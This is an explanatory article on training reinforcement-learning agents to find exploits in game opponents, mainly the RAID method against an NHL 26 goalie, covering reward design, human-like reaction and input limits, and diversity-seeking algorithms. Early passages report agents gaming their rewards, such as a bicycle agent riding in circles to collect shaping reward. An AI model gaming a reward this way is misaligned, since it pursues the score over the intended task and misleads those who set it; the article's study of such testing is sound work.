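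A well-known failure shows what happens without the cancellation. In lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. A hockey agent could do the same if it received 0.01 for each metre the puck moved closer and lost nothing when the puck moved back. Carrying the puck ten metres out and in again would add 0.1 per lap, so ten laps would be worth as much as a goal. Penalising the agent when the puck moves back removes the problem.

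The reward for scoring chances is a bigger concern in exploit testing. It depends on how highly the game rates each shot, and it doesn't have the safe form. We can compare two strategies when a goal earns 1 and each shot earns an extra 0.5 times the game's estimate of its chance of scoring.

| Strategy | Game's estimate | Actual goal rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary close-range shot | 50% | 80% | 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05 |
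| Odd shot from a bad angle | 5% | 90% | 0.90 + 0.025 = 0.925 |

The odd shot scores more often, but the agent gets more reward from the ordinary one. These numbers are invented, and Fuchs and colleagues don't publish the weights they used. With a weight below about 0.22, the odd shot would bring more reward. But the bias always favours shots that the game already rates highly. An exploit is likely to be a shot that works far better than the designers expected, so this reward may be lowest for the strategies a tester most wants to find.

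Dropping the scoring-chance reward could slow learning. There is also some evidence that the reward's bias wasn't overwhelming, because some agents surprised the researchers by learning to score without taking a shot, which earns no scoring-chance reward. These goals appeared only in later experiments, where an agent received no reward for strategies that earlier agents had found. They show that the search could find unusual strategies, though it might have found them sooner with a different reward. The study doesn't compare the same search with and without the scoring-chance reward, which would show how much the reward matters.

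### Twenty runs, two strategies

Fuchs and colleagues ran this setup 20 times to see what it finds by itself. Each run started with different random settings in the networks and different random events in the game. The runs took between 16 and 152 minutes.

All 20 agents ended up with one of two strategies. Nine learned a snapshot, a quick shot, from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven learned a backhand shot from the right. Within each group, the agents shot from similar positions.

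The reward explains much of this. A goal counts the same however the agent scores it, and knowing a second way to score adds nothing. If an agent uses strategy $i$ on a share $w_i$ of its attempts, and that strategy scores at rate $p_i$, its overall goal rate is

$$\sum_i w_i\, p_i \;\le\; \max_i p_i.$$

If an agent has one strategy that scores 90% of the time and another that scores 60%, it scores 75% of the time by alternating between them and 90% by using only the better one. Training therefore removes the weaker strategy, even though it might be a serious exploit that the designers would want to fix. When two strategies are about equally good, the agent has little reason to switch, and luck early in training can decide which one it settles on. The split of nine and eleven fits this explanation.

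The randomness bonus may not prevent the collapse. In theory, SAC gives equal probability to equally good actions, but its policy usually describes each stick setting with a bell curve, which has only one peak. If the agent can beat the goalie on the left or the right, a bell curve centred between the two sends the forward straight at him. When Delalleau and colleagues used SAC's method of comparison to train a policy to match a target with several peaks, the policy settled on a single peak, even with a more flexible curve.

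The bonus also rewards variety in individual inputs, which is different from variety in ways of scoring. An agent can vary its stick movements on the approach and still finish with the same backhand every time.

This setup may be able to find more than the two strategies that appeared in the 20 runs. If each run had a 5% chance of finding a third, the probability that all 20 would miss it is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. But repeating the search is an inefficient way to find more strategies. Unless the method changes, the agents are unlikely to find anything else until developers fix the goalie against both shots. If the designers decide that the shots are fine, someone has to change the reward to exclude them. RAID, the main contribution of the NHL study, makes that change automatically after each agent finishes.

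### A different algorithm can find a different weakness

*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017), an older study, suggests that the learning algorithm also affects which weakness an agent finds. The researchers trained agents to play a 2001 Nintendo fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. They mainly wanted to compete with professional players, but they first trained the agents against the game's computer-controlled fighter at its highest difficulty.

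The study compared two types of algorithm. A Q-learner estimates the value of each action and mostly picks actions with high values. An actor-critic trains a separate policy, along with a second network that estimates how well that policy is doing. Both used the same game, the same 54 controller actions and the same reward, which was 1 for a knockout and −1 for being knocked out, with small adjustments for damage dealt or taken.

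The actor-critics and Q-learners both beat the computer's fighter and reached similar average rewards within a day. The actor-critics attacked and counter-attacked much as people do. The Q-learners consistently learned to make the opponent kill itself. They moved to the edge of the platform and let the opponent begin a two-part attack. The first blow landed, but the second missed and carried the opponent over the edge.

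Luring the fighter off the platform is a clear exploit, but the actor-critics did not find it. A studio that had trained only actor-critics would have learned only that its fighter could lose a normal fight. Repeating the runs would probably not have helped, since Firoiu and colleagues found little difference between runs of the same algorithm, much like the two strategies in the hockey baseline.

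The researchers don't explain why the algorithms got different results. The reward for damage may have contributed, because the trick requires the agent to take a hit first, while ordinary fighting earns small rewards along the way. But the Q-learners had the same reward and still found the trick. The algorithms also explored differently. The Q-learners tried actions in proportion to how promising they looked, while the actor-critics had a bonus for randomness.

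Because SAC combines Q-functions with a separate policy, the result doesn't show which strategy SAC would have found. The study covers only one game and two old algorithms, but it still gives testers a good reason to try a second algorithm before concluding that an opponent has no other weaknesses. Fuchs and colleagues report results only for SAC.

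## Limiting the agent to what a human player can do

An exploit does a game little harm if only a machine can carry it out. Southey and colleagues therefore ignored tiny target spots in *FIFA 99*, since even a pixel that always produced a goal wouldn't matter if players couldn't hit it reliably.

The limits have to apply during training, because testers who let the agent play without them and threw out the inhuman exploits afterwards would probably lose useful results. Training tends to keep only the strongest strategy, so an agent may settle on a trick that needs superhuman timing, and the testers may never see a slightly weaker one that any player could learn.

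### Four limits on control

*Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on contests between game-playing programs and people, treats what a program observes, what actions it can take and how fast it reacts as separate questions of fairness. For an agent with a game controller, it helps to separate four limits on control. The table gives the setting Fuchs and colleagues chose for each.

| Limit | What an agent could do without it | Setting in the NHL 26 study |
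|---|---|---|
| Available inputs | Move the forward or the puck in ways no controller allows | Two sticks and five buttons, at most one button at a time |
| Decision rate | Press and release a button dozens of times a second | One decision every 5 frames |
| Smoothness of movement | Throw a stick from one edge to the other in a single frame | Exponential moving average with a factor of 0.2 |
| Delay between seeing and acting | Answer the goalie's move on the very next frame | None mentioned |

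Fuchs and colleagues say the decision interval and the smoothing prevent the agent from using superhuman movement or reaction time. These settings support the claim about movement better than the claim about reactions.

None of the four limits restricts how precisely the agent can aim, which was the problem with the winning pixel. A smoothed stick still settles at exactly the angle the agent selects. The varied starting positions and SAC's randomness give some protection against strategies that fail with any error, though the randomness may shrink as the agent improves.

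### Buttons and decisions

The study doesn't give the game's frame rate. At 60 frames a second, which is common, 5 frames last

$$\frac{5}{60} \approx 0.083 \text{ seconds},$$

or 83 milliseconds (ms), and the agent makes 12 decisions a second.

This is a sensible minimum for a single press. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes agents built with human limitations and takes 80 ms as the shortest time a person holds down a key. If the hockey game holds a button for the whole decision interval, the agent's shortest press is about as long as a person's.

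The agent makes twelve decisions a second, or 720 a minute, while *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) reports that top *StarCraft* professionals rarely exceed 400 actions a minute. The comparison is rough, because someone playing a hockey game moves two control sticks continuously and the agent often repeats its previous action. But at that rate the agent can still produce bursts of separate inputs that few people could match.

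Unlike a player, the agent can't press two buttons at once, so it can't find any weakness in the goalie that can only be exploited that way.

### How much the smoothing slows the sticks

An exponential moving average blends each new stick position with the previous smoothed one. If $x_t$ is the position the agent asks for and $s_t$ is the position the game receives, then

$$s_t = \lambda x_t + (1 - \lambda)\, s_{t-1}.$$

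If the stick starts at rest and the agent outputs a full push to the right at every update, then after $n$ updates the stick has covered a fraction $1 - (1-\lambda)^n$ of the distance.

Fuchs and colleagues give a "smoothing factor" of 0.2 without a formula. The term usually means the weight of the new input, so $\lambda = 0.2$, but some software uses it for the weight of the old position, which would make $\lambda = 0.8$ and the smoothing much weaker.

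| Updates | If the new input has weight 0.2 | If the old position has weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 89% | over 99.99% |

The study also does not specify how often the game updates the average. With a weight of 0.2 on the new input, the stick needs 11 updates to cover 90% of the distance. That takes about 0.18 seconds if the game updates the average every frame, or 0.92 seconds if it updates only at each decision. With the weights reversed, so that the new input has a weight of 0.8, the stick needs only two updates, which take 0.03 or 0.17 seconds.

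A human player can push a stick to its edge in much less than 0.92 seconds, so smoothing at that setting would make the agent miss any exploit that depends on a quick flick. At 0.03 seconds, the smoothing would hardly restrict the agent. A studio that wants to copy the method should record real players' stick movements and choose the smoothing to match them.

Even strong smoothing has workarounds. An agent that needs a small movement quickly can command a large one and then correct it. With a weight of 0.2, commanding a full push moves the stick 20% of the way in one update. The smoothing also applies only to the sticks, so the agent can still start a button deke at any decision.

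### A decision interval is not a reaction time

An agent that decides every 5 frames can still react faster than any person. It responds at once if the goalie moves just before a decision, and at most 5 frames, or 83 ms, later if he moves just after one. For an interval of $f$ frames, Firoiu and colleagues give the average delay as $(f-1)/2$ frames, which is 2 frames, or 33 ms, for the NHL agent.

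People react much more slowly. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults to press a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 ms on average, or 213 ms after correcting for monitor and mouse delay. The youngest group, aged 18 to 24, averaged 218 ms, or 200 ms corrected. Console players' screens and controllers also add delay, so the uncorrected figures probably fit them better. The task was also easy, with only one possible response, whereas a hockey player has to choose between several.

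Woods and colleagues estimated that just detecting the bull's-eye took 131 ms. The NHL agent's longest wait is shorter than the time an average person needs to notice that something changed.

Regular players may react faster than the general population. In *Psychomotor Performance in Esports Players* (Szabo, Stoian and colleagues, 2026), 35 people who played *League of Legends* for at least 20 hours a week reacted about 45 ms faster with the right hand than 36 people who played little or not at all. The researchers used a browser test and didn't record the participants' computers or screens, so better equipment may explain part of the gap. Subtracting the full 45 ms from the youngest group's corrected average still leaves 155 ms, nearly twice the agent's longest wait.

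If the agent reacts faster than people can, its results can overstate how well some exploits work for human players. Suppose the goalie commits to one side at random 150 ms before the shot, and the forward chooses a side by pressing one of two buttons. The agent sees which way the goalie goes and shoots at the other side, so it scores every time. A player who needs 200 ms to react has to guess and scores half the time.

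Some exploits don't require fast reactions. If the goalie always goes left after a certain deke, a player can learn this and shoot right without waiting to see the goalie move. An agent with fast reactions can find both kinds of exploit, and testers can't tell from its goal rate alone which kind it has found.

Reaction speed can change what an agent learns as well as how well it plays. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) treats the decision interval and the delay as separate settings in a simple fighting game, *Footsies*. The game's slowest attack takes 11 frames to become dangerous, so an agent with no delay can block it after seeing it start, while an agent with a 12-frame delay has to predict it. Agents trained without a delay came to rely entirely on reacting and failed against an opponent that stood still, which agents with a 12-frame delay beat nearly every time. These agents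 trained against themselves instead of a fixed opponent, so a delay wouldn't necessarily change the hockey agent in the same way.

### Exact positions

The NHL agent also gets exact numbers for the goalie's position and movement, which a player has to judge by eye. It can therefore learn to shoot only when the gap beside the goalie's leg exceeds a certain width, even if no player could tell that gap from a slightly smaller one.

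*Navigation and Exploration in 3D-Game Automated Play Testing* (2020) recommends that an agent standing in for a human tester have human limits on observation as well as control. Simmons and colleagues limited observation by making their agents ignore small changes. Depending on the agent, a change in speed had to exceed roughly 7 to 11% to register, and a change in angle had to exceed 4.5 to 8%, with adjustments for very small values. They took these ranges from experiments on human vision.

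Such filters are easy to get around by accident. Simmons and colleagues point out that their agents still received their craft's exact turning speed, and could use it to work out the angle that the filter was supposed to blur. The hockey agent's inputs overlap similarly, since a program could work out a hidden position from an exact velocity. To prevent this, a studio would have to blur all the related numbers.

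### Adding a real delay

Firoiu and colleagues add a delay with a queue. Each action the agent chooses goes to the back of the queue, and the game carries out the action at the front. With $d$ actions waiting and a decision every $f$ frames, the average reaction time is

$$d f + \frac{f-1}{2} \text{ frames}.$$

Firoiu and colleagues consider 12 frames, or 200 ms, the shortest reaction time plausible for a human. The NHL agent could match this with a queue of two actions, since $2 \times 5 + 2 = 12$. They also show their agent which actions are waiting in the queue. The NHL agent already receives its last eight actions, so the change to the hockey setup would be small.

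The delay makes learning harder because the agent must choose each action without knowing what the situation will be when it takes effect. To have full information, the agent must consider the queued actions as well as the state of the game. With $|A|$ possible actions and $d$ of them in the queue, this multiplies the number of situations by $|A|^d$. The *Super Smash Bros. Melee* experiments in the previous section used 54 controller actions, so a queue of four would multiply the number of situations by $54^4$, or about 8.5 million.

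*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* used agents that reacted in 2 frames. The agents stayed fairly strong with a delay of 2 or 4 frames, but their performance fell sharply at around 6 to 10. In the later paper *At Human Speed*, Firoiu and colleagues trained agents for a day against the game's built-in fighter at its highest difficulty, with delays of up to 250 ms. Agents with longer delays learned more slowly and earned less reward in the end.

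To compensate for the delay, Firoiu and colleagues gave the agent a second network that predicts the state of the game when the action will take effect. Against one of the world's top 50 players, an agent with a 12-frame delay won 3 of 8 games with the prediction network, and a similar agent without it lost all 6 of its games. But against the built-in fighter, prediction made the results slightly worse for the same training time. Firoiu and colleagues explain that this opponent is mostly deterministic and easy to exploit, so the extra computation wasn't worth it. Testers may therefore be able to use the simple queue when the opponent they are testing is also predictable.

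Agents can play very well even with human reaction delays. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents for the game *Blade & Soul* with an average delay of 230 ms, chosen to match professional players. The most aggressive version won 11 of its 12 games against professionals. A hockey agent with a similar delay could therefore still find strong strategies, though it might need more training.

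### Slow agents in Street Fighter II

In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (May 2026), Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers found that agents can exploit a built-in opponent while making decisions much more slowly than a person. They trained agents to play Ryu in *Street Fighter II: Special Champion Edition*, which runs at 60 frames a second, against another Ryu controlled by the game's scripted program at eight difficulty levels. The agents saw only the screen image and learned with PPO, the on-policy algorithm mentioned earlier.

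Nguyen and colleagues varied the decision interval and tested each agent in 100 games against the Ryu it had trained against. Each agent then played 20 games against each of 11 characters it had never faced. The last column of the table shows the average of those 11 win rates.

| Decision interval | Time between decisions | Win rate against Ryu | Average win rate against unseen characters |
|---|---|---|---|
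| 4 frames | 67 ms | 74% ± 8.5 | 14% |
| 8 frames | 133 ms | 89% ± 6.4 | 11% |
| 16 frames | 267 ms | 100% ± 2.6 | 7% |
| 60 frames | 1 second | 100% ± 2.6 | 10% |

An agent that decides once a second can't respond to individual punches, yet it won every game. Nguyen and colleagues also let some agents choose how long to wait before each new decision. These agents mostly chose long intervals, regardless of how much health they had left or how close the opponent was. The researchers examined one of these agents and found that it kept repeating the same few moves, which the scripted Ryu couldn't counter.

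Long intervals make such strategies easier to find, because the game keeps repeating the chosen action until the next decision. *Footsies* offers a simple calculation. One of its special attacks requires the player to hold the attack button for 60 frames and then release it while pressing forward or back. An agent that decides every 4 frames has to choose an attack action 15 times in a row. Half of the six actions include an attack, and two of the six are suitable for the release, so an agent that acts at random succeeds with probability

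$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{15} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.00001,$$

or 0.001%, as McDonald and colleagues report. With a decision every 60 frames, the agent needs only one attack action followed by the release, and the probability rises to one in six. By the same logic, the hockey agent's 5-frame interval may make it hard to find an exploit that requires holding one input for a second or more.

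The slow agents may also have had more practice. All agents trained for 10 million steps. If a step is one decision, as is usual, the 60-frame agent played 15 times as many frames as the 4-frame agent. The win rates therefore don't prove that slower decisions are better in themselves, but they show that the exploits didn't need fast reactions.

Strategies fitted to a single opponent can be expected to do poorly against other characters, but those characters could also be beaten. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch against any one of them, allowing intervals of up to 32 frames, it could win 100% of its games. Each character seems to have its own weakness, so a studio with a dozen opponents should run a separate search for each. Training an existing Ryu agent for 2 million more steps against the new character was less reliable, with a win rate of 100% against Chun-Li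 but only 5% against Ken.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest training deliberately slow attackers as a test of how exploitable an opponent is, since this takes few resources. A studio could add one to the NHL search. If an agent that decides only twice a second still scores on most attempts, testers can be fairly sure that the strategy doesn't depend on quick reactions. If it fails, the goalie may still have a weakness that a normal player is fast enough to exploit.

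A slow agent can still exceed other human limits. The *Street Fighter II* agents could perform special moves as single actions, while a person has to enter a sequence of stick movements and a button press with the right timing. Many players can do this, but the agent's win rate doesn't show how hard its strategy is for a person to perform.

### Trying the strategy by hand

An agent with human limits doesn't necessarily play like a human. Simmons and colleagues gave their agents a delay of 140 to 190 ms before an action took effect, a recovery period after each new input, a minimum press time and the blurred perception described above. They compared these agents with 20 people in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft using a main engine and side thrusters. The people pressed the side-thruster keys 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 for the limited agents and 6.12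 for agents without the limits.

Across 22 measures of play, the limited agents resembled the human players more than the unlimited agents did. But their distance from the human group was still about 3.5 times the distance between two random halves of that group. They corrected the craft's tilt after 131 ms, while people took 286 ms. This was a small, informal pilot, but it suggests that a plausible list of limits can still leave an agent with abilities that people lack.

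To check directly whether people can reproduce the strategy, testers would watch a recording of the agent, practise for a set time and then make perhaps 100 attempts. Their goal rate can replace the agent's in the calculation of excess from the first section. Suppose the designers want a certain scoring chance to succeed 30% of the time, and the agent scores on 90% of its attempts. If practised testers score on 75%, the excess for human players is at least 45 points. If they score on only 35%, it is 5 points, and the designers may decide to leave the goalie unchanged.

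A poor result from testers is weaker evidence of what players can do than a good one, because players may spend months on a trick that testers tried for an afternoon, and may find a simpler version that works nearly as well. The *FIFA 99* researchers expected people to struggle with the timing of the button sequences. In Go, however, a human learned an attack that a program had found against KataGo and used it to win.

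Fuchs and colleagues don't report such a test for their agents, but they do report that six of the strategies matched exploits human playtesters had already found in the same version of the game. This is good evidence that people can carry out something close to those six, whatever effect the smoothing or the missing delay had. For the other strategies, they report the agent's goal rate but not a human one. Playtesters already have to imitate a strategy by hand to check that a developer has fixed it, so they could also try it before anyone changes the goalie and measure how well it works for a person.

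## Finding many different exploits instead of one

The 20 plain training runs against the NHL goalie produced only two strategies. RAID (Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery) changes the reward so that an agent gets no reward for repeating a known strategy. Fuchs and colleagues use it to train a series of agents, each of which has to score in a way that earlier agents didn't.

### The RAID loop

The program keeps a list of known strategies, which normally starts empty, and repeats these steps:

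1. It creates a new agent with random network settings.
2. It trains the agent against the goalie with SAC, but pays no reward for strategies similar to any on the list. Training stops when the goal rate reaches 90% or stops improving.
3. It takes the best version of the agent and lets it play until it has scored 100 goals.
4. It describes the agent's strategy by the average shot position and the most common shot type in those 100 goals.
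5. If the agent's goal rate is at least 10%, it adds the description to the list.

If $z$ is the strategy used in an attempt and $Z$ is the current list, the agent's reward is

$$r(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z \text{ is similar to a strategy in } Z, \\ r_{\text{base}}(z) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the reward from the plain setup. Suppose one shot scores 95% of the time, a second 93% and a third 60%. Once the first two are on the list they earn nothing, and the third becomes the best shot available.

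The list stays the same while an agent trains, so each agent faces an ordinary learning problem with a fixed opponent and a fixed reward. Every agent has to learn to skate and handle the puck from scratch, which takes time, but it doesn't inherit habits built around a shot that no longer earns a reward.

Fuchs and colleagues don't explain whether they also withhold the small rewards for moving the puck towards the net. The agent receives these rewards before it shoots, when the program can't yet identify which strategy the attempt will use.

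Testers can also add strategies to the list by hand before the first agent starts. These might be shots that the designers want to work, or exploits that the studio knows about but hasn't fixed. The agents then look for other strategies.

### When two shots count as the same

A strategy $z$ is new if, for every strategy $z'$ on the list,

$$\text{type}(z) \neq \text{type}(z') \quad \text{or} \quad \lVert \text{pos}(z) - \text{pos}(z') \rVert > 2 \text{ m}.$$

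A shot earns nothing only if it has the same type as a listed shot and comes from within 2 metres of it. If the list contains only a single backhand, for example, a forehand from the same spot still earns something.

| New shot | Distance from the listed backhand | Same type? | Does a goal earn a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backhand | 1.5 m | Yes | No |
| Backhand | 2.5 m | Yes | Yes |
| Snapshot | 0.5 m | No | Yes |

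Fuchs and colleagues chose this rule after talking to the NHL developers. A tester who finds the results too similar can raise the radius to 4 metres, which enlarges the excluded area around each shot from about 13 to 50 square metres.

The rule depends only on the shot, but it also led agents to take different paths to the shooting position. The agents from iterations 12 and 13 skated from opposite sides to almost the same place, where one shot with a backhand and the other with a snapshot.

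The number of strategies on the list can still differ from the number of weaknesses in the goalie. Two backhands taken 2.1 metres apart count as different strategies even if both exploit the same mistake by the goalie. Two dekes that fool the goalie in different ways count as the same strategy if both end in a backhand from the same spot, so the second would earn nothing and the testers might never see it.

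### What the two runs cost

Fuchs and colleagues ran RAID twice with different random seeds. One run took 48 hours for 30 iterations, and the other took 14 hours for 10. In its first ten iterations, each run found both strategies from plain training and eight more. Most strategies appeared in both runs, but each run found at least one that the other did not.

In the longer run, 19 of the 30 agents passed the 10% threshold. The first ten all passed, but only three of the last eleven did, and the researchers then stopped the search by hand. They don't report how long each iteration took. If all 30 took the same time, 1.6 hours, the time per accepted strategy rose from 1.6 hours for the first ten agents to about 5.9 hours for the last eleven.

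| Iterations | Accepted strategies | Estimated hours | Estimated hours per accepted strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 16.0 | 1.6 |
| 11–19 | 6 | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| 20–30 | 3 | 17.6 | 5.9 |

The true figures may differ, because an agent that quickly reaches 90% stops early, while one that improves slowly can train much longer. The shorter run averaged 1.4 hours per iteration, close to the estimate for the early part of the longer run.

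The goalie may still have weaknesses after an iteration fails. RAID leaves weak strategies off the list because the agent may have got stuck, and another agent might score more often with the same shot from the same place. The next agent therefore gets the same reward as the one that failed, but with different random settings. Iterations 26 and 30 each succeeded with an unchanged list after three failures in a row, so a studio that stopped after three failures would have missed both strategies.

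The 10% threshold is low, so an accepted strategy is only a candidate for human review. A shot that scores 12% of the time may be working as the designers intended.

### Goals without a shot

RAID can exclude only what its description of a strategy captures. Fuchs and colleagues originally recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, but some agents scored without shooting. The program recorded nothing for those goals, so it couldn't stop later agents from earning rewards for the same trick.

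The researchers fixed this by using the puck's last position before the goal whenever there is no shot. The fix is simple, but someone had to notice the problem first. Exploits often break assumptions about how people play, and the person who writes the strategy description may share those assumptions.

### Agents with two shooting positions

Averaging the shot positions causes another problem. In the shorter run, the eighth agent took wrist shots from two areas, depending on where it started. About a third of its 100 goals came from more than 2 metres from the average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for those shots.

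It can get worse. Suppose an agent scores half its goals from a point on the left and half from a point 5 metres to the right. If the left point is at 0 metres, the average position is

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 5 = 2.5 \text{ m}.$$

Both points are 2.5 metres from the average, so neither falls inside the 2-metre circle. The next agent can learn the same behaviour, earn the full reward and add the same useless description to the list. The circle also covers a spot in the middle that the agent never shot from. If a different exploit with the same shot type works there, RAID will withhold the reward for it.

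When the goals are split less evenly between the two points, RAID excludes one of them. Suppose the points are 5 metres apart and 70% of the goals come from the left one. The average position is then 1.5 metres from the left point and 3.5 metres from the right one, so later agents earn no reward for scoring from the left but can still earn it from the right. RAID excludes neither point whenever the left one's share is between 40% and 60%.

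Labelling an agent by its most common shot type has a similar flaw. An agent that scores 51 goals with backhands and 49 with snapshots is listed as a backhand shooter, with a position averaged over both kinds of shot. Fuchs and colleagues have seen agents that mix shot types in this way.

They suggest clustering the shots with a method such as k-means, which groups points around several averages. RAID could then list each group separately. A simpler fix would be to keep all 100 positions and withhold the reward near any spot that produced, say, at least ten goals. Neither change would need more training, since the program already collects the goals.

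### Keeping the best solution of each kind

RAID tries to find many solutions that are both good and different from each other, a problem that researchers in *quality diversity* have studied for years. A well-known method is MAP-Elites, from *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses some features and divides their possible values into cells. In hockey, each cell could be one shot type in one 2-metre square of ice. MAP-Elites then tries to find the best solution for every cell.

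The algorithm starts with some random solutions, then repeatedly picks a stored one, alters it at random and tests the result. The new solution goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse one. The finished map would show a tester how well the best shot found of each kind works, including kinds the goalie usually saves. It would resemble the maps the Alberta group made for *FIFA 99*, but each cell would hold a policy that can react to the goalie.

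MAP-Elites needs a great many tests (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018, *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*), which is a serious drawback for a slow game. One computer ran FC 25 at about 600 frames a second across five copies. If the hockey game ran at that speed and an attempt took 300 frames, the computer could play two attempts a second. A search with 1.5 million tests, the number in a 2026 study described below, would take almost nine days with one attempt per test. One attempt is too few to estimate a goal rate well, and ten attempts per test would take almost three months.

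As in the *FIFA 99* searches, testers would also need to rerun the final solutions, because a mediocre shot that scores several times by luck can keep a better shot out of its cell.

Both MAP-Elites and RAID depend on features that a person chose. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) argues that such features limit the search to kinds of variety that someone thought of in advance. Its method derives features automatically from how often a policy visits different situations. The goals scored without a shot support this concern, although testers would probably find automatic features harder to understand than shot type and distance.

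### Rewarding agents for being recognisable

Another group of methods rewards agents for behaving in ways that reveal which agent is playing. Fuchs and colleagues discuss two examples. Gregor and colleagues used the final state of an attempt to tell behaviours apart, while Eysenbach and colleagues used all the states visited along the way. Both maximise *mutual information*, which measures how much the state $S$ tells an observer about the identity $K$ of the agent:

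$$I(K; S) = \mathcal{H}(K) - \mathcal{H}(K \mid S).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about which agent it is before seeing the state, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally likely agents, the mutual information is one bit if they always finish in different places, and zero if knowing where an agent finished doesn't help identify it.

Mutual information doesn't take distance into account. Two agents that always shoot from spots 10 centimetres apart get the full bit if the program can tell the spots apart, the same as two agents that shoot from opposite sides of the net. Eysenbach and colleagues also trained without any reward for a task, so a studio using their method to find exploits in a hockey game would have to add the reward for goals.

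SMERL, a descendant of their method, makes this combination by adding the reward for being recognisable only once an agent performs well enough at the task. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, tested SMERL in three scenarios from a football simulator and counted strategies by the route the ball took between players. Four agents trained with SMERL found 1.0 to 1.3 different strategies on average, while four plain training runs with different random seeds found 1.7 to 2.7. The test was small, with three repetitions per scenario, but it suggests that a diversity reward can produce less variety than repeating plain training.

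### DOMiNO

DOMiNO, from Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, measures how far apart the agents' behaviours are. It describes each agent $i$ by a list of averages $\psi^i$, such as the average positions and speeds of the body parts it controls. It then trains all the agents at once to maximise

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_i \min_{j \neq i} \lVert \psi^i - \psi^j \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^i \ge \alpha\, v^1,$$

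where $v^i$ is the task reward that agent $i$ earns. Each agent tries to move away from whichever other agent is most similar to it, while still earning at least a share $\alpha$ of what the first agent earns. The first agent ignores variety and only tries to do the task well.

Each of the other agents receives a mixture of task reward and diversity reward. DOMiNO gives the task more weight when an agent's task performance is below the required level and less when it is above. With $\alpha = 0.9$, ten agents controlling a simulated two-legged body learned to stand in different ways, for example on one leg, with the legs apart or while stamping.

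The required level matters a lot in exploit testing. If the first hockey agent scores 90% of the time and $\alpha$ is 0.9, every other agent has to score at least 81% of the time. A strategy that scores 60% of the time where the designers wanted 20% would not meet this requirement, although the designers would want to fix it. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.11 would lower the requirement to about 10%, the same as RAID's threshold.

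DOMiNO doesn't automatically solve the problem with agents that shoot from two positions, because it also compares agents by their average features. If shot position were the only feature, an agent that shoots equally often from the left and the right would look the same as one that always shoots from the middle. More features could separate them, but somebody has to choose those features or train a network to produce them.

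### DUPLEX in a racing game

DOMiNO's results come mostly from simulated bodies that stand or walk. In *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX*, Leon, Riccio and colleagues (2024) tried DOMiNO in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* to get a set of agents that drive fast laps in different styles. All of DOMiNO's agents drove in a similar way, even when the other agents needed to earn only 1% of the first agent's reward, which should have left plenty of room for variety.

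DUPLEX also trains its agents together and rewards them for keeping their average behaviours apart, but it scales the diversity reward to the size of the task reward so that neither overwhelms the other. It gradually removes the diversity reward when an agent's performance drops too far. In *Gran Turismo 7* this produced agents that were both competitive and different. When the diversity reward stayed in place regardless of performance, the most diverse agents differed mainly in how they failed to finish the lap.

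RAID avoids that last failure because it never rewards an agent for being different. For example, a hockey agent that finds a new way to miss the net gets no reward for it.

Fuchs and colleagues cite the DUPLEX study by Leon and colleagues as evidence that DOMiNO is unstable in complex games. They attribute this to DOMiNO learning its description of behaviour at the same time as the behaviour itself. That explanation doesn't fit the *Gran Turismo* result very well, because Leon and colleagues used the version of DOMiNO that keeps running averages, which they consider more stable, and it still failed. They suspect that the way DOMiNO balances its rewards limits exploration. DUPLEX also shows that agents can learn together in a complex game, although training took at least seven days, and Leon and colleagues leave open whether the method can produce more than twenty meaningfully different agents.

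### Comparing attackers by whom they beat

*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) compares strategies by which opponents they do well against. Its method builds on GAME, a version of MAP-Elites that evolves both sides of a contest in turn. In a cat-and-mouse game, GAME first looks for many ways to catch a fixed group of mice, then picks some of those cats and looks for ways to escape them.

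Choosing a varied group of opponents for the next round is the hard part. Anne and colleagues hold a tournament in which every new candidate plays every opponent from the previous round. If two candidate cats both do best against opposing mouse A, then B, then C, they count as similar, even if one is better overall or they move differently. A cat that does best against mouse C counts as a different kind of challenge. The method groups the candidates by these rankings and keeps the one with the best average result from each group.

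The researchers compared the tournament version with GAME's original selection, which groups candidates by how their games look, and with random selection. They used *Pong*, the cat-and-mouse game and a game with two pursuers and two evaders, repeated each experiment 20 times and gave every version 1.5 million tests. In the cat-and-mouse game, the best cat from the tournament version typically beat 57% of all the mice, compared with 42% for the original selection and 40% for random selection. The original selection was not significantly better than random selection.

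That last result suggests that shot position can be a misleading measure of variety, since two hockey strategies can look different and still exploit the same mistake. Detecting this through rankings requires several opponents, but a studio usually has several versions of its goalie, such as different difficulty levels or development builds. It could try each of RAID's strategies against all of them. If two strategies fail against the same versions, they may well depend on the same weakness, and developers could investigate them together.

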